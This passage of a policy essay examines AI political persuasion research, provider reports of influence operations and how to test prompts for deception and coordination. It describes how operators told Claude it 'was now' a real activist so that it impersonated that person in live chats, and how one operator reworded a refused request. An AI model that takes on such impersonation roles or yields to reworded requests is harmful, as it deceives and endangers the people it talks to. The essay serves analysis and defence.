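Researchers paid nearly all of these people to take part, whereas campaigns have to get voters' attention themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that a voter must first receive a message and then accept it, and that most experiments measure only acceptance. Outside a study, a voter can ignore the chatbot, leave after one line or hear the other side's reply an hour later. Participants in the *Science* experiments could collect their fee after two turns and chose to stay for seven on average, but they had already agreed to join a study.

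The best field evidence is from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic arose naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income.

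Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Hidden persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by one percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the open chat changed it by 21 points. These points do count people who changed sides.

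The effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open chat's effect. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

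The experiment imitates a provider secretly steering its own users, which is a different problem from a customer's campaign. A candidate's chatbot would argue openly, so its effect on a voter who stayed to talk might be closer to that of the open chat. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures that suggest few voters would seek out such a chat. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. None of these experiments measured how far a campaign's own chatbot moves unpaid voters, so the 21-point result shows what a conversation can do but shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

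### Tailored wording and chosen recipients

Giving a model personal information about the participant made it only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. Depending on the method, the model received the person's initial opinion and reasons, or those plus nine details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts added 2.3 points.

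Other researchers have found much the same. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three studies comparing targeted and untargeted AI messages, none of which showed a significant difference. However, Velez and colleagues cite an experiment in which opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the messages were targeted. A chat is also somewhat personal already, because it adapts to what the user says, so the 0.43 points measure only what personal data adds to that.

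*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* gives a better reason to worry about tailoring. Language models may remove the work of profiling people and writing for each of them, and if tailoring costs almost nothing, a campaign will do it even for a small gain. Tailored messages may therefore become common, but that doesn't make them powerful.

Targeting also means deciding whom to contact, and this may matter more than the wording. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. A chat with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the added signatures came from people who already supported the petition, although the chats changed opinions mostly among those who hadn't. A campaign that knows which voters already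 support it could therefore use AI to get them to act, and direct its arguments at other voters.

Campaigns sorted voters this way long before AI, and these experiments didn't measure whether AI does it better. Elaborate targeting also doesn't guarantee an audience. Anthropic found a commercial platform, built with Claude, that used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies along racial, religious and royalist lines. The platform also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, but Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's content had spread into real communities.

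### The price of a persuaded voter

AI-written text can persuade people without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in three experiments with 4,829 people, on policies including a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Text that is cheap to produce could therefore have a large effect if enough people read it.

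Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs to get people's attention. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a political chatbot, then ran a second set that offered a dollar for doing so. They also priced chats with paid participants on Prolific, a survey platform, and compared all of these with YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. They assumed that a chatbot conversation would produce five extra supporters per hundred people, roughly the effect that remained about a month after an earlier experiment.

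| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated votes at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat through a Meta ad, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 | – |
| Chat through a Meta ad, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, if the ad reached 130 million adults |
| Chat with a Prolific participant | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, using every active American member |
| Unskippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from a month-long campaign |

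In the unpaid Meta trial, nearly all of the $3.68 was spent on getting someone to start talking, and only about five cents went to running the model. If generating text were free, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to about $73, while a model twice as persuasive would halve it.

The chatbots' apparent advantage in the table depends on a very lopsided assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a YouTube ad's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% for the ads but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. At 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chats. We can use these figures to see where the money goes, but not to determine which method is cheaper.

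A campaign might avoid most of the recruitment cost by texting people whose numbers it already has, though Chen and colleagues did not estimate the cost of doing so. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. These conversations combine cheap text with the format in which AI persuades best, so they deserve more concern than additional mass emails.

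### How far real operations reach

The known influence operations also had more trouble finding an audience than producing text. Most of the content in the nine cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build a following. Their low reach therefore doesn't prove that they would have failed.

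The widest reach in Anthropic's cases came through state media, including FM and shortwave radio and global television. In the Central African Republic, for instance, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station reportedly founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Claude made production easier, but the material reached people through the station's daily broadcasts to its own audience and through local news outlets that carried it.

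OpenAI similarly reported in October that campaigns that placed false stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators of one set of Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk reports that one of these outlets had almost two million Facebook followers, while the operation's social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

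That is only about six articles a month, far below any volume limit a provider could reasonably set. AI mainly improved the quality of the writing. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the Iranians write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago.

A Russian operation reached a politician with even less text, relying mainly on a forged identity and a provocative subject. The operators say they posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera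 from entering Poland.

None of this measures persuasion, because an outlet's followers may never open the article and neither company could say how many readers changed their minds. But the operations that spread most widely relied on someone else's audience and a false identity, and a ban on deception already covers the false identity.

### True arguments and unequal access

Even if AI turns out to be very persuasive in real campaigns, that wouldn't mean a provider should stop it, because changing minds by argument is what politics is for. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes the democratic ideal as voters weighing the evidence and yielding to the "unforced force of the better argument". The chatbots that changed the most minds did so by supplying facts. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers this good news on the whole, but acknowledges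 that political sides may compete to find, distort or invent the facts they need.

This defence works only if the facts are true. In the *Science* experiments, fact-checkers (mostly AI, which the researchers validated against professionals) rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, told Science News that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

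The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Listeners also don't notice the errors. In the contest with the debaters, the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. A campaign therefore doesn't need to lie, but it also has little incentive to correct its chatbot's errors.

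The appeal to argument is also weaker when the aim is to get people to act. In the petition experiments, information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The most effective was a mixture that also used emotion, small commitments that led to larger ones, and anticipated regret. Most people accept these familiar campaign techniques from a volunteer on the doorstep, but they don't fit Argyle's ideal.

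A serious counter-argument is that, even if every claim were true, the better-equipped side may beat the side with the better argument. Besides the familiar worry that AI favours the already powerful, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that providers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every user had equal access. By contrast, AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* predicts that cheap chatbots will help campaigns that can't afford large staffs.

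The cost figures only partly support AEI, because a poor campaign can afford five cents for a conversation but perhaps not the ads that bring someone into one. A ban would remove the cheap conversations and leave rich campaigns with their advantage in buying attention. It also wouldn't reduce providers' own power, since they would still decide what political speech their models may help with.

### Limits on volume, targeting and chatbots

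The persuasive power of honest mass messages is a weak reason to limit their volume. AI makes text cheaper, but campaigns could already send one email to a million people, and the hard part is still getting them to read it. A small effect could decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out, but so could leaflets or doorstep visits. A provider might have other grounds for a cap. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions than about AI swinging votes. Chen and colleagues allow that flooding social media could be more cost-effective than chatbots. A provider that caps volume for these reasons should present the cap as a precaution.

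The evidence for restricting tailored wording is weaker still. OpenAI's rule against segmented campaign messages probably gives voters very little protection from persuasion. If the objection is that campaigns use personal data without consent, a privacy rule would address it more directly. Letting AI choose whom to contact warrants more caution, because the petition results suggest that the choice of recipient affects who acts. But until someone compares AI with the methods campaigns already use, banning that use of AI would also be a precaution.

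The evidence for a limit is strongest for public-facing campaign chatbots, since conversation is the format in which AI clearly persuades well. But OpenAI's complete ban goes further than the evidence requires. A provider could allow a labelled chatbot that answers from material the campaign has checked, and test it for false claims before launch. It could also cap the length and speed of replies. Those caps removed AI's advantage in the contest with the debaters, but they would give voters less information and make them wait for it. Because the effects of persuasion fade over months, a restriction in the last weeks before a vote would reduce AI's influence on the result more than the same restriction a year earlier. However, voters also have the most reason to question a candidate in those weeks.

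## Writing the test for deception

A reviewer can check a prompt for deception by asking what the audience would wrongly believe if the user's plan worked. This is more practical than asking whether the prompt is "deceptive", because the word is too broad. In political messaging, people may be wrong about who is speaking, whether the speaker is human, who is paying, how many people agree, or what the facts are.

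It helps to ask these five questions separately, because a message can be deceptive in only one respect. For example, a candidate's signed letter that includes an invented figure misleads people only about the facts. A letter from an invented pensioner can mislead people about who is speaking even if every figure is correct.

| Does the message mislead people about... | Does OpenAI forbid it? | Does Anthropic forbid it? | Permitted | Prohibited |
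|---|---|---|---|---|
| who is speaking? | Yes, as impersonation or deceit | Yes | A householder writes about electricity prices under a pen name | A newspaper letter from an invented power-station engineer |
| who is paying? | Only under general bans on deceit and astroturfing | Yes, explicitly | A power company publishes an article under its own name | An economist's article that hides the company's fee |
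| how many people agree? | Yes, for fake letters, comments and endorsements | Yes | 300 real customers sign one letter | One person sends letters from 300 invented customers |
| whether a human is speaking? | Only as deceit, in the usage policy itself | Yes | A city's chatbot explains a new tariff and says that it is AI | A chatbot has instructions to call itself Anna, a volunteer |
| what the facts are? | Only as deceit or election interference | Yes | An essay calls the tariff unfair | A leaflet quotes words the minister never said |

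The permitted examples pass the test for deception, but OpenAI might still refuse some of them as lobbying.

OpenAI's rule on the fourth question is hard to find. In its 2026 election post, OpenAI says its policies prohibit "deception about the origin of AI-generated content". The OpenAI usage policy contains no such line, so a developer who reads only the policy has to infer the rule from the word "deceit". Anthropic explicitly requires chatbots to display a disclosure notice at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

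### Anonymous authors and invented witnesses

A rule about who is speaking can't simply require real names. The best-known defence of anonymous political speech is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, a 1995 US Supreme Court decision. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, so the state's elections commission fined her $100, although nobody suggested that the leaflets were false.

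The Court ruled for McIntyre by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that an author may stay anonymous for fear of retaliation, or so that readers judge an argument without prejudice against the person making it. He also pointed to the *Federalist Papers*, in which three men argued for the US Constitution under the single name "Publius". Ohio said that requiring names informed voters and deterred fraud. Stevens replied that readers learn very little from the name of a private citizen they don't know, and that Ohio had separate rules against false campaign statements. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier by removing accountability.

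The ruling limits only American governments, so a private company may still demand names. But the reasons for anonymity apply equally to a provider's customers, some of whom live in countries where criticising a minister is far more dangerous than it was in Westerville.

Writing anonymously withholds a fact from readers, while inventing a witness gives them a false one. Readers of an unsigned leaflet can see that the name is missing and trust the leaflet less if they like. Publius made arguments that readers could check for themselves. But readers who trust an invented engineer's warning that the grid is about to fail are relying on experience that nobody has.

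A reviewer can test whether a persona is deceptive by replacing its name with "Anonymous". If the message is about as convincing as before, the name was probably an ordinary pseudonym. If the message is much less convincing because readers no longer think an expert, an eyewitness or a neutral outsider is vouching for it, the persona was deceptive.

McIntyre's leaflets show that the test needs some tolerance. She signed them as "parents", in the plural, though she acted alone apart from some help with distribution. Strictly speaking, the signature exaggerated how many people agreed with her, but most readers know how loosely people use such names. A sensible reviewer would therefore let it pass, but would not pass forty invented parents, each with a name and a street.

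Read literally, Anthropic's rules could prohibit what McIntyre did. She was her own sponsor, so hiding her name would also have broken the ban on concealing a sponsor. An exception for individuals who speak for themselves at their own expense would fix this. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it treated rules on disclosing campaign spending as less intrusive than a rule that forces an author to sign a leaflet.

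### Ghostwriting, parody and AI drafts

Ghostwriting is acceptable because the speaker adopts the words. A candidate who reads a speech, agrees with it and delivers it will have to answer for it, whoever wrote the first draft. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the named person will see the text before it goes out.

Hiding the sponsor of a message is still deceptive when the speaker has really adopted the message as their own. Anthropic describes a user who had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. It linked the user with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user's restrictions kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. The aim was to present material that served one party to the war in Sudan to the UN as evidence from independent local witnesses. Even if both speakers had believed every word, the listeners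 would have been wrong about who was behind the testimony.

Parody attributes invented words to a real person, so it deceives anyone who misses the joke. Anthropic's exemption for "clearly disclosed" parody is a safe rule, but it may exclude good parody, which often lets readers work out the joke themselves. Disclosure is also easily lost. A satirical account may identify itself in its profile, which won't appear in a screenshot of a single post. A fair reviewer would judge written parody in its original setting and be stricter with realistic audio and video, which are easily mistaken for real recordings once they circulate on their own. OpenAI already takes a similar approach to images. When someone asks for a picture of election interference, ChatGPT produces a cartoonish illustration instead of a photorealistic scene, which OpenAI says leaves room for social commentary.

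Undisclosed AI drafting is the most common of these boundary cases. If a candidate signs a letter that a model wrote, readers are right about who is speaking, and a human takes responsibility for the words. The letter is permissible under the five questions. A "personal story" that the model made up for a real constituent is not, because the constituent's signature doesn't make the events true. Some readers will still feel they should have been told about the AI. Researchers have tested whether knowing about it would change readers' response to the letter.

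### What labels and disclosures change

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label's estimated effect, compared with no label, was 0.11 points, give or take about two points, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

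Some earlier work seems to contradict this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their opinions. People may say they distrust AI and still change their minds.

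A chatbot might be different, because the user is talking to the machine itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* by having 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that tried to persuade them on behalf of an unnamed campaign.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
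| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Telling people the chatbot's goal halved its effect on them. It also made them less accepting of the campaign's methods and more willing to see the campaign penalised. However, the disclosure quoted the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal, which would make most people suspicious. A simpler disclosure, such as "we built this chatbot to win your support", might reduce the effect less.

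Labels have more effect on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, while an argument is no weaker when a machine wrote it. Labels can also do harm. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label made readers doubt headlines even when they were true or written by humans.

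The evidence on disclosing a state source is more mixed, and the effect depends largely on whether people notice the disclosure. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed Americans videos from RT, a Russian state channel. In their second experiment, a video accusing the mainstream media of inventing stories about Russian interference lowered trust in those media by 5%. YouTube's label, placed under the video, reduced this loss of trust. When the researchers put the same words inside the video frame, viewers' trust was indistinguishable from that of a control group that had watched a film about birdwatching.

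Twitter's small grey tags did much worse. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested them on 2,555 Americans and found no measurable effect on belief in false tweets. Depending on the version, only 15% to 31% of participants correctly recalled the tag. Among people who trusted state media, tags naming China or Serbia made false tweets slightly more believable.

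These outlets weren't hiding, but a typical influence operation is. In *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021) attached prominent warnings, such as "Russian government account", to posts under false identities. The warnings made Twitter users of both parties less likely to believe the posts. On Facebook, they worked only for Democrats, and only when they named Russia. Engadget's *Facebook's 'state-controlled media' labels appear to reduce engagement* offers some evidence from real use. After Facebook began labelling state-controlled media, sharing of the labelled posts fell by 34% and likes by 46%, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

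Most of these results come from surveys, and Velez and colleagues have shown that persuasion can be much weaker in ordinary use. The results still suggest that disclosure rules should concentrate on the sponsor and the purpose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are AI. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors but doesn't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the advertising rule is the better model for persuasive AI.

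A provider could adopt that model for chatbots now by requiring any chatbot built to persuade to state, where users can't miss it, who runs it and what it is for. An AI label on written text would do little to make the text less persuasive. A provider might still want one for the sake of honesty, because people like to know, but it would have to weigh that against the unfair suspicion that labels create. A chatbot that claims to be human can still do harm, because someone who thinks that Anna is a volunteer may tell her things they would never tell a campaign's software.

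### Who decides what is true

False factual claims are the hardest part of the test. An operator knows whether a supposed engineer exists and who paid for an article. But whether a claim that "electricity prices have doubled under this government" is misleading may depend on the starting year, inflation, and whether "prices" means household bills or wholesale prices.

The argument for covering false claims is that naming the source doesn't correct them. A party can put its name on a leaflet, disclose that it used AI and still invent a quotation from its opponent. Betzer and colleagues found that fact-check labels lowered the average rating of false tweets from 1.92 to 1.73 on a four-point accuracy scale, while tags naming the source had no measurable effect. The comparison favors the fact-check labels because they were easier to see. If a policy doesn't consider whether claims are true, a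 provider may have no grounds to refuse to write a lie that the user will sign, even when the user openly asks the model to make one up.

The objection is that the provider would become a judge of political truth. It would apply its judgement to millions of users, usually without hearing from them, and each side would notice the mistakes that hurt it. The model may also be out of date or wrong.

Ohio's rules against false campaign statements, which the *McIntyre* majority had treated as a better tool than requiring writers to name themselves, ran into this problem. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing the congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus called this false and complained to the elections commission. His lawyer threatened the billboard company with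 legal action, and the company refused to put up the advertisement. A federal appeals court struck down the rules in 2016, partly because they covered immaterial falsehoods and exposed intermediaries such as the billboard company. Like that company, an AI provider has little to gain from any one customer's message and can easily avoid trouble by refusing.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. It would forbid users from fabricating evidence, such as quotations, documents, statistics and events, and from giving false instructions about how to vote. A reviewer can often see fabrication in the prompt ("make up a survey showing that...") and can check voting dates against official sources. The rule would leave opponents and journalists to challenge disputed interpretations. A real drawback is that it would miss false figures that a campaign supplies.

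The model can recover some of that loss without the provider punishing anyone. It can say that it found no support for a figure, suggest a more accurate wording, or decline to write the sentence. It needs much less certainty to do these things than a provider needs to close an account. Anthropic's clause on false political information is a reasonable standard for what Claude should try not to write, but it is too vague to justify a ban.

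### Three cases from September 2026

The LKM Company's network of about 70 news sites is the easiest case to judge. The articles carried the names of journalists who did not exist, so readers were misled about who was speaking. Each site posed as an independent local newsroom, yet on September 11, 2025, several published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Readers who found the story on two sites would have thought that two newsrooms had confirmed it. Fake commenters on X also made the articles appear to attract interest.

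Some of the LKM articles were rewrites of real journalism, and a few may have been accurate, but even accurate articles would have failed the test for deception. The opposite political slants were not deceptive in themselves, because a publisher may openly own both a left-wing paper and a right-wing one. If LKM had named itself as publisher on every site and dropped the invented reporters, the reviewer would have had to look at individual stories and ask who had paid for them. Because the journalists were fake, the reviewer could identify the deception without knowing who had paid.

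The Russian state-media case covers four accounts that did different things. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the website of RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Both brands are openly Russian, but other outlets then repeated the stories so that they seemed independently confirmed. The same user spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish-language service also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel, which presented pro-Kremlin stories as local commentary. In both instances, readers could see a publisher's name and still be wrong about where the claims came from.

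The employee who wrote tickers and voiceovers for a Russian state broadcaster is a harder case. The channel's name was on the screen, and Anthropic reports no disguise specific to that work. The users tried to hide their identities from Anthropic rather than the audience, so a policy should treat that as a separate offence. The scripts may still have been false, and they should be checked because the broadcast's sources included Russia's foreign intelligence service and defence ministry. If they weren't false, this was openly attributed propaganda, which a rule against deception should not prohibit.

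People may not know who funds a publisher even when it openly uses its own name. When Nassetta and Gross first tested YouTube's label, in grey, only 36% of the people who saw the label knew that RT was state-funded. A provider can reasonably expect a publisher to identify itself, but not to ensure that every viewer understands what the name means.

In the third operation, an Iranian exile network had Claude pose as a real activist. Anthropic linked the network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, but could not verify how far the group's leadership controlled the work. The operators cloned the activist's Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy the style, and then told Claude in Persian that it was now the activist. The impersonating accounts also sent a fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 people.

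The contacts who chatted live with Claude apparently mistook it for a human and were wrong about who was speaking. The headline also misled its recipients about the facts. Elsewhere, the network promoted the group's political programme with AI-generated avatars that looked like average Iranians, and hid that they were artificial.

The activist's consent would have protected their right to their own name, but the contacts would still have confided in a machine they took for a friend, in a country where political contacts can be dangerous. The comparison with ghostwriting also fails, because a speaker adopts a speechwriter's words before they reach the public, while nobody can adopt a live reply before it is sent unless they read it first. Sympathy for the group's cause doesn't change these answers, though some people think exiles who oppose a repressive state deserve different rules.

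### Signs of intent in a prompt

Operators often reveal what they want the audience to believe when they tell the model how to write. Most of these requests also have an innocent explanation. The examples below come from Anthropic's September 2026 cases.

| The user asks the model to... | Example | Innocent explanation | What would point to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound like ordinary citizens | The Kenyan tweets | The writer wants plain language, or dialogue for a play | The posts will appear as real people's opinions |
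| remove a source's or sponsor's name | A fake Malaysian news site cut the names of Russian and Chinese state outlets from their stories | The name will appear elsewhere on the page | The finished page never names the source |
| make text look less like AI | The Russian-speaking operator at a Central African radio station | Many people dislike stock phrases | A false byline |
| drop caveats and state a claim as confirmed | A user in the Russian state-media operation | The user has since checked the claim | The user offers no new evidence |
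| invent reporters and their biographies | Several operations | A novel, or sample data for testing software | The names appear on a live news site |
| write as a particular real person | The MEK network | The user writes speeches for that person | The text goes straight to people who know the person |
| leave out the group's name | The MEK network's first Instagram posts | The campaign wants to introduce the issue first | The account poses as neutral news |
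| reword a request that the model refused | The Malaysian platform's operator | The refusal was a mistake | The new wording hides the same purpose |

Some of these signs are much stronger evidence of deception than others. A request for text that sounds less like AI is almost no evidence, because so many people make it. An instruction to present an unverified claim as fact, right after the model has warned about it, is much stronger. Several signs together are stronger than any one of them, unless they share the same innocent explanation. For example, a novelist may well want invented reporters, plain speech and no trace of AI style for the same book.

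The clearest evidence of deception is the user's own description of the plan. Two examples are hard to interpret innocently. The operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news network wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". In an internal report, the UAE operation called the apparent independence of its social media network its "greatest strategic asset".

Careful operators will learn not to write such things down, especially once providers publish what they look for. When the purpose is unclear, the model can ask where the text will appear and under whose name. An honest user can usually answer in a sentence, and if a dishonest one lies, the provider has a specific false statement to compare with whatever appears later.

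## Writing the test for coordination and scale

Every campaign, union and petition drive coordinates people. Organisers settle on a message, hand out sample letters and ask supporters to post on the same day. A usage policy that treated coordination as manipulation would forbid most collective politics. The harm comes when an audience mistakes messages from one person or source for the separate opinions of many people.

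### Facebook's term and its critics

Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, defined it as accounts or pages working as a network to deceive people about who runs them and what they are doing. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, explained that Facebook looked at behaviour because most of what manipulation campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if real supporters posted it. Domestic campaigns with no government behind them counted as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if fake accounts were central to the operation. Facebook applied a milder rule to spam and fake engagement, with penalties starting at warnings and reduced visibility.

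The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020) that "coordinated inauthentic behavior" sounds technical but no one really knows what it means. Coordination and authenticity are matters of degree. Facebook hadn't said how many accounts make a network, or whether hiding a financial tie makes an account inauthentic. Outsiders couldn't check its decisions because the platforms held almost all the evidence about which accounts were fake.

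One of Douek's awkward examples dates from June 2020, when teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally and inflate the expected attendance. They deleted their videos to hide the plan and swapped advice on signing up with fake details. Facebook's head of security policy said this wouldn't have met the company's definition, since it involved no fake accounts and didn't mislead users of the platform itself. Douek asked whether people would have found the stunt as funny if Russian or Chinese youths had done the same to another event.

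In the other example, 14 large Facebook pages that presented themselves as independent published the same Daily Wire articles at the same time with the same text. Facebook again found no violation of this rule, because the accounts weren't fake. Months later it admitted that the pages had broken its rules on branded content.

Facebook's two answers are consistent with each other, but they depend on the fake accounts, and the word "coordinated" hardly matters to them. Other platforms drew the boundary elsewhere. François and Douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, point out that Twitter's public archive of information operations included only those linked to a state, that Google had never precisely defined its category, and that TikTok had borrowed Facebook's term without explaining it.

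These differences affected a real case in September 2020, when Facebook and Twitter acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, part of a conservative youth organisation. McGregor (2020) recounts in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* that The Washington Post had reported that the group was directing a coordinated effort to comment on news posts. Facebook disclosed the network as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but neither Twitter nor Google included it in their equivalent reports. Columbia Journalism Review quotes McGregor as saying that enlisting supporters to post together is "actually a routine campaign practice".

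Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since rewritten the definition several times. In November 2026, its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy limited the term to particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central, the same person or people control the network, and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Meta has removed an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. It has also removed the wider policy's mention of deception about how popular something is.

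The current wording has little to do with coordination in the ordinary sense. It can cover one person with fifty false identities, but it doesn't cover fifty real party members who post the same text, however closely they work together. That answers some of Douek's questions, though Meta still decides what counts as "particularly sophisticated". The definition also suits a company that can inspect accounts. An AI provider often sees only the request for fifty posts, so it needs a test it can apply to the user's plan.

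### Counting voices and people

One way to apply the distinction is to compare how many people appear to be speaking with how many actually are. The "speaker ratio" below is an invented illustration, not a measure from any company's policy.

Speaker ratio = people who appear to be speaking ÷ real people who agreed to say it

| Situation | People who appear to be speaking | Real people who agreed | Ratio |
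|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate emails two million voters and signs the message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A union sends 5,000 letters, and each member approves their own | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| The union sends 5,000 letters, but only 4,000 members approved theirs | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| One operator writes 50 posts for 50 fake accounts | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Fifty influencers agree to post for money and hide the payment | 50 | 50 | 1 |
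| A lobbyist writes one letter as an invented engineer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The size of the audience makes no difference, so the candidate's email scores the same as a letter to one neighbour. A ratio well above 1 means someone has manufactured agreement. In a large campaign, a ratio only slightly above 1 can still be a serious problem. The union that scores 1.25 has attributed statements to 1,000 people who did not make them, so a reviewer should look at the difference between the two numbers as well as the ratio.

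The ratio test doesn't catch the influencers. They are real people who agreed to speak, but their followers don't know they were paid. In Kenya, hired influencers often flood social media with hashtags during political campaigns, according to a BBC report cited in DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024). The test also misses the invented engineer. Both cases need the separate rules on hidden sponsors and false identities, because the ratio only measures whether people are wrong about how many speakers there are.

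The test also depends on what counts as agreeing. A worker who ticked a box on joining the union ("you may use my name in campaigns") hasn't agreed to a particular letter about electricity prices. A reasonable standard would be that people see the text, or at least a fair summary of its position, before it goes out in their name. They needn't have written any of it, so form letters would pass.

A provider will rarely know either number. It has to estimate them from what the user says about names, accounts and consent, and sometimes it will have no evidence.

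### Kenya, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United States

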